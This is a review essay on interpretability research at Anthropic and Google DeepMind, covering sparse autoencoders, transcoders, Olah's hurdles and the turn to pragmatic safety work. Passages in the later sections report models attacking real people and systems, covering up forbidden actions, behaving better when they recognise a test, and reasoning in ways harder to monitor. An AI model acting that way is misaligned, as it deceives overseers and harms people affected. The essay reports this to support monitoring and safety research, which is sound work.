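Lower loss also doesn't ensure that a dictionary covers the subjects a researcher cares about. The loss is an average over the training data, so a rare subject hardly affects it. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found few features specific to bioweapons in their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 34 million features. The most relevant ones were about dangerous or illegal items in general. After they added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data, the feature that best predicted harmful prompts was about modifying pathogens. They gave examples but no measurements. If the result holds more widely, a missing feature may only mean that the SAE was trained on too little text about the subject. Bricken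 and colleagues thought finding every feature in a layer might take more computing power than training the language model itself.

### Detecting and steering

A dictionary could be useful even if nobody could say whether its features were the right ones. The first problem is that simpler tools can often do the same jobs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a stand-alone note from October 2024, Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to detect prompts related to bioweapons. Classifiers that used SAE features were competitive with those that used raw activations, and did better in some tests. People can also read the features, which could help them notice when a classifier was relying on an accidental pattern in its training data.

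In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them partly on kinds of prompts not seen in training. The baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Those using about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions was also worse than the baseline, so the SAE had lost some of the information that mattered. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

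These results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Anthropic's researchers studied one narrow subject, and they had already found that adding data on it gave the SAE better features. DeepMind's researchers studied harm in general and hoped a handful of features would be enough, since a dictionary would be easiest to understand in that case. The two groups also had different goals, and a classifier that only matches a probe's performance is worthwhile if the goal is to understand its decisions, but not if the goal is only to catch harmful prompts. DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority after these results, and later described a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

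Early results on steering were mixed. Arthur Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind found that one SAE feature for anger worked better than a direction other researchers had used to make GPT-2 XL write angrily. For weddings, the SAE features that looked relevant worked much worse than the original direction. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) then compared many methods on a large benchmark. Prompting steered the model best, and SAEs were not competitive at either steering or detecting concepts.

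Neurons are another alternative to dictionary learning. The ones that Shone and Dunlap used as detectors usually performed worse than trained classifiers, as DeepMind's SAE features had. But neurons were useful when researchers didn't know what to look for and so had no labels. They helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, seemed only to hide it.

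Dictionaries may likewise be better for discovery than for detection. Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones of Anthropic illustrated this in March 2024 with the sentence "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier researchers had used about 1,500 athletes' names to study how models complete it. With an SAE, the Anthropic researchers needed only one sentence to find a basketball feature. They also found, unexpectedly, that a feature for the ends of names mattered for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth but not for Serena Williams. They guessed that the model linked tennis to "Serena" alone. When they changed surnames to Smith, the model kept its prediction only where the name feature had mattered little.

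Discovery is difficult because there is so much to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 400-token reply gives 20,000 feature activations, and many of them concern only syntax or wording. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson of Anthropic tried training an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, which would leave only 50 feature activations in this example. When they asked an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, it wrongly answered 95. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

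Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both SAEs on other conversations. It picked out the right turn from ten 95% of the time using the ordinary features and 74% of the time using the averaged ones. When asked which set described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged features 77% of the time. Ordinary features often contain exact phrases from the text, which makes a turn easy to identify without explaining much about it.

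### Dictionaries that match the output but not the mechanism

A feature can be readable and fire at the right moment without affecting the model's answer. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic gave an example in May 2026. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both fired on "green" and seemed to mean the same thing. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

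To test whether such connections help in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could steer the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group, and its rankings were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most, which is the usual way to interpret a feature. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. In a group of five, these scores correspond to an average position of 2.8 and 2.4 for the right feature.

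Lindsey tested the causal role of features more broadly in April 2024, by setting individual features in a four-layer transformer to zero or doubling them. He compared the damage to the model's predictions with the effect of other changes of the same size. The preliminary results indicated that features affect the model significantly more than chance would predict. This is good evidence that the feature directions affect the model's predictions, but a direction can do that without being a step in the model's own computation.

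The problem is more serious for transcoders, because researchers use them to trace computations. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described early versions in January 2024. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output, whereas an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations. The team couldn't say whether the transcoder's features were better than an SAE's, but the features' weights connect directly to earlier and later parts of the model, which makes circuits much easier to follow. However, the training doesn't require a transcoder to compute the output in the same way as the layer.

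In August 2025, the stand-alone note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* showed that a transcoder can misrepresent how a network computes absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, the transcoder learned a separate feature for it, although the network processed it like any other input.

A smaller example shows how the sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose a layer returns the absolute values of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training data contains only the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A faithful transcoder has one feature for each number. On (1, 1), both are active at strength 1, and the penalty is 2λ. Now consider a transcoder with these three features, where any negative strength becomes zero:

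| Strength of the feature | What it adds to the output |
|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | (1, 0) |
| $x_2 - x_1$ | (0, 1) |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | (1, 1) |

This transcoder also gives the right output for all three inputs. On (1, 1), only the last feature is active. Its direction has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ, and training favours the unfaithful version. The difference appears only if we change the input slightly. For (1.1, 1), the layer returns (1.1, 1), but the transcoder returns (1.2, 1.1), so its second output changes even though the second input hasn't.

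This suggests training the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how they respond to small changes in its inputs, a remedy the August 2025 note explored. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out the problem, and a test of interpretability wouldn't reveal it either, since a feature for "both numbers are 1" is easy to understand. In a circuit diagram built from such a transcoder, that feature would look like a reasoning step that the model never performs.

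## From explaining the whole model to near-term safety work

Lindsey recalls that for years the main aim of Anthropic's team was a complete account of the model's mechanisms. One wrong step in a circuit diagram is a minor problem if researchers use the diagram only as a source of ideas to test, but a much bigger one if the diagrams are supposed to add up to that complete account.

An early paper from the team, published in 2021, compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) traces the reasons for the project to that paper. Models do unexpected things in new situations, some of them harmful. Readable source code might let researchers explain the harm, and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody has built yet. Anticipating problems is harder, because a partial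 account may be enough to explain one bad answer, but ruling out others takes a nearly complete one.

In May 2023 the team saw superposition as the first obstacle to remove. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called the current research a foundation and described what the team hoped to build on it, including a way to scale up to large models. Some of that work was under way by January 2024. In that month's issue, Chris Olah, Shan Carter and three colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the team had grown and, given its dictionary learning results, would concentrate on three areas over the coming months.

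Several other notes in the issue are about larger models. In an eight-layer transformer, features in the last layer looked much like those in the one-layer model, often firing on single tokens and predicting the next one. Earlier layers had more abstract features, such as one for text with strong negative emotion. In models with billions of parameters, the team found features that fired for the same concept in many languages. But the team wrote that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that it had found them all. A complete account requires all of them.

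### The five hurdles of July 2024

Six months later, Olah listed the main remaining problems in a note called "The Next Five Hurdles". A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, followed by getting from understandable parts to an understanding of the whole model, with attention superposition a distant third. Work at Anthropic and elsewhere had since made a lot of progress on superposition. The five hurdles left were missing features, cross-layer superposition, attention superposition, interference weights and "zooming out". Olah was fairly optimistic because people had hardly explored these problems, and because they didn't block one another as superposition had, so the team could work on them in parallel.

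Olah wrote a separate note on missing features, which are the ones a dictionary fails to recover. They turned out to be the most awkward problem for a complete account of the model.

In cross-layer superposition, a network spreads a feature or computation over several layers, so no single layer shows it clearly. Brian Chen and Olah had described a related case in January 2024. One neuron in their one-layer model responded to text like "it's", "and/" and "many of", and no other neuron distinguished the three. The model still made sensible predictions for each, because its output also used information that bypassed the neurons. An SAE trained only on the neurons couldn't have distinguished the three cases.

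The team's main response was the crosscoder, introduced in a preliminary note in October 2024. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it reads the activations of several layers and rebuilds them all from one shared list of features. A feature that persists through ten layers then appears once instead of ten times. In February 2025 the team published another preliminary note, on using crosscoders to find differences between two models. Its circuit-tracing work of March 2025 used a transcoder built on the same principle, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. This makes circuits shorter and easier to read, but it also makes it easier for the transcoder to do in one step what the model does in several, which adds to the worry about faithfulness.

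Progress on attention has been slower. The first toy example of attention superposition had already needed reinterpreting. In July 2024, Nicholas Turner and three colleagues at Anthropic had trouble reproducing a more basic result, the tables from the 2021 paper that explain one-layer transformers as collections of skip-trigrams. Their results were unexpectedly sensitive to details of training. In the best runs, about 25–75% of the entries were interpretable skip-trigrams. The team advised suspicion of results when less than about 10% of entries are interpretable, because the researcher may be seeing patterns that aren't there.

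The circuit-tracing method of March 2025 took each head's attention pattern as given, so it showed what information moved but not why the head attended where it did. The team published an update on attention the following month, and that summer it published a method for explaining attention through pairs of features, one at each of the two positions the head connects. In May 2026 it released HeadVis, which the feed relayed by RSS Parrot describes as an interactive tool for understanding how attention heads behave. Researchers can now explain more of what a head does on a given prompt, but they are still building tools to find out what heads do in general.

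Interference weights are accidental connections between features whose directions overlap. Suppose an earlier feature writes along (0.6, 0.8), and an unrelated later feature reads along (0, 1). The weight between them is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which could easily be as large as a weight the model relies on. A researcher can't tell from the weight alone that the connection is accidental.

The team got around this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Two layers with 10 million features each have 100 trillion possible connections between them, but if only 50 features in each layer are active on a token, at most 2,500 of those connections matter there. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was the main reason the team had studied attribution graphs. They had come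 to see interference as a central problem for reasoning about a model beyond single prompts. Attribution graphs avoid interference by giving up the generality that a complete account needs, so the problem remains unsolved. The measurements that followed in 2026 were on a tiny language model.

Zooming out is the step from many small explanations to a picture of the whole that a person can use. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to length, a chain of reasoning a hundred times longer would take hundreds of hours. Anthropic suggested that AI might help make sense of the results. AI systems are far better at research now than they were then, so zooming out may be the hurdle whose difficulty has changed most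 since Olah wrote the list.

### Features too rare to find

In his note on missing features, Olah compares them to dark matter. The team had trained an SAE that recovered 13 million features, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude had also learned about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about which streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If the same holds for the model's other knowledge, it has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or 1.3 billion. Claude also had information about Olah himself, but the team was a long way from finding a feature for him.

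These features are hard to learn because they are rare as well as numerous. Suppose a coffee shop comes up once in every billion tokens. Ten billion tokens of training data would mention it ten times, and learning a feature for it would hardly reduce an SAE's average loss. Training compute grows with both the number of features and the number of steps, so a dictionary with 100 times as many features would need 100 times as much compute for the same number of steps. If the new features were also 100 times rarer, the SAE would need 100 times as many steps to train on each of them as often as it now does on the common ones, which would bring the total to 10,000 times as much compute.

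Olah thought features like these might be the vast majority, and that without a breakthrough it might be effectively impossible to recover any below a certain frequency. A dictionary learning method orders of magnitude more efficient would change this. He didn't rule out such a method but considered it very uncertain. He suggested studying rare features indirectly in the meantime, as astronomers do with matter they can't see.

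Olah pointed out that rare features matter less because they are seldom used, and researchers don't need to find a feature for every coffee shop to make a model safe. But a model might also have a rare feature for a harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. The bioweapons experiment suggests that researchers can find some rare features by adding text on the subject to the training data. That works only for subjects they think of, whereas one attraction of a complete account was that it might reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

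Even the features the team had found covered their concepts imperfectly. In the same issue, Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic distinguished a feature's specificity (how often the concept is present when the feature fires) from its sensitivity (how often the feature fires when the concept is present). The team had mostly measured specificity, because they could check it by reading texts on which a feature fires. To measure sensitivity, they had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short passages. They found that the loose descriptions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* didn't fit the features perfectly. They also saw some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but weren't sure this explained all the gaps. A dangerous subject may therefore be present even when a feature for it doesn't fire.

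### The priorities update of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now focuses on research likely to affect AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is thinking at different levels of abstraction. The announcement was a separate post, whereas the January 2024 priorities had appeared in an issue of the Updates.

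Most of Lindsey's reasons are about what safety work needs now. One is that reading what models write may become a less effective way to monitor them. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitoring it will require inspecting their activations.

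Models have also misbehaved in ways that call for investigation. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. The team has recently put a lot of work into investigating such cases, including an incident in cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and which parts of the context drove its decision. These are natural questions for interpretability, and because they concern particular events, investigators can answer them without a map of the whole network.

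Another reason the post gives is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating activations into text is going better. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, even where it has no immediate use.

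*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that Anthropic has learned a great deal from SAEs and attribution graphs, but that they "don't speak for themselves" because their outputs are still complex. A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a written description. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

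This still trains for reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can contain enough correct information to rebuild most of the activation and also include false claims. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside assessment, reports that the descriptions contain false claims and depend on which layer the researcher examines. It advises auditors to confirm a recurring theme by other means before treating it as a finding. It also warns against rewarding a model for activations that produce harmless descriptions, since the model might learn to satisfy the reader. Still, the method was useful on one coding benchmark, where the descriptions for 26% of problems suggested that the model had recognised an evaluation.

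### Google DeepMind's turn and the case for carrying on

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues wrote that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering to work on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. They had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Most existing methods also struggled with large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length, which is the behaviour that now matters most.

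The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) came from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at noticing that it was being tested. Lindsey's group subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda pointed out that the method was simple and had worked better than more complex ones.

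DeepMind's team now ties each project to a "proxy task", a measurable task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the larger goal. Its account of its SAE research explains why. For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. In the same post, the team says that after six months it had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable representation of any activation, which was the reason for studying them. Nobody knew what a lower but still substantial reconstruction error meant, or how low the error had to be. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, though the results were mostly disappointing.

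The two teams moved in the same direction for partly different reasons. DeepMind's team argues mainly that researchers easily fool themselves without a practical test, while Lindsey puts more weight on the fact that models are harder to monitor and have already caused incidents. Neither says the original goal is impossible. DeepMind's team accepts that it might be achievable with more time and investment, and doesn't ask everyone to stop pursuing it.

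Some people think even this concedes too much. In a comment on DeepMind's post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, and that asking in advance how a project will be useful steers people away from it. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change, least of all before they had them. Ngo feared that a generation of safety researchers was settling for small improvements without knowing they could aim for deep understanding. One reply was that small improvements account for the vast majority of progress in the world, and can reduce the risk a great deal even if they never "solve" the problem.

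*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a narrower complaint about the pragmatic approach. Interpretability methods take extra work, but they have to compete with easier methods that never look inside the model. The research that survives is whatever did well on the metric, which may not be what produced understanding. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder. A reader can't trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and the statement may be invented, so the essay argues that the method fails both as an explanation and as a monitor. That seems too harsh because the tool can still prompt further checks, but it is a fair warning about what researchers lose when they settle for a description instead of a mechanism.

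Cammarata is more hopeful and thinks researchers have taken a needlessly hard route. In this view, a network's neurons and circuits are already its readable parts, so researchers can study them directly, with AI agents running experiments at scale, and don't need a dictionary first. Cammarata retrained the old image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Cammarata calls the result the first non-trivial neural network that feels mostly understood, but presents the larger argument as a working hypothesis.

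If Cammarata is right, some of Olah's hurdles change. A network has a fixed list of neurons, so researchers can't miss any of them the way a dictionary misses features. But Llama-3.1-8B has fewer than half a million neurons, and Olah estimated that a model like Claude has over a billion features. Most rare knowledge would therefore have to lie in combinations of neurons, which fits the finding that many neurons usually contribute to recalling one fact. Researchers would still need to work out what the combinations mean and understand the model at a larger scale. An image classifier that one person mostly understands is evidence that this can be done, though a language model that plans and writes software is a much harder case.

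### What the notes can reveal about the change

The Updates have shrunk to one note an issue, and the October 2026 note has only three paragraphs. It describes how Kola Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the Jacobian lens, in a project Ayonrinde led in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The original lens estimates how changes in a layer's activations affect what the model goes on to write, averaged over many positions in a text. Some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. The new version sorts activations into clusters, makes a separate estimate for each and learns how to combine the estimates, mostly by discarding the bad ones. In tests at Anthropic, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. The experiments are in a longer post on LessWrong, so the note is closer to an announcement than to the lab-meeting talk described in its opening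 paragraph.

The note in the June issue also came from the Fellows Program. The team's other publications suggest that its permanent staff had not stopped exploring. Between the November 2025 and May 2026 issues, the team's site carried a link to work on models that answer questions about their own activations, a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, HeadVis and the paper on natural language autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap published their neuron experiments on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in November 2026, although the results would have suited the Updates. Much of the decline is therefore due to work being published elsewhere. It is harder to tell whether the team tries fewer odd ideas than it used to, because a small idea that might once have made a two-paragraph note may now go unpublished if it isn't worth a page of its own.

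The aim also changed, and signs of this appear in the Updates before Lindsey announced it. In 2024 many of the notes were about how to train SAEs. The April 2025 issue, according to the site's index, included work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In August 2025, Isaac Kauvar of Anthropic examined how a persona changes the model's response. In these notes, the team used its tools to study particular behaviours instead of improving the tools. Anthropic now describes its interpretability research in similar terms, saying that it began with mapping mechanisms and has moved towards applying its methods to real models.

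The team chooses what goes into the Updates, which limits what readers can infer from them. The notes are unusually open about failure, but they include only the failures that someone thought worth writing up. Outsiders don't know how many other ideas the team tried, so they can't work out how often its ideas succeed. When a problem disappears from the notes, the team may have solved it, dropped it or continued the work in private. Private work may become more common as interpretability tools go into production, since a company has reasons not to publish the weaknesses of a monitor it relies on. The Updates can also report changes late. When Lindsey explained the new priorities, the team had already been moving towards them for about a year.
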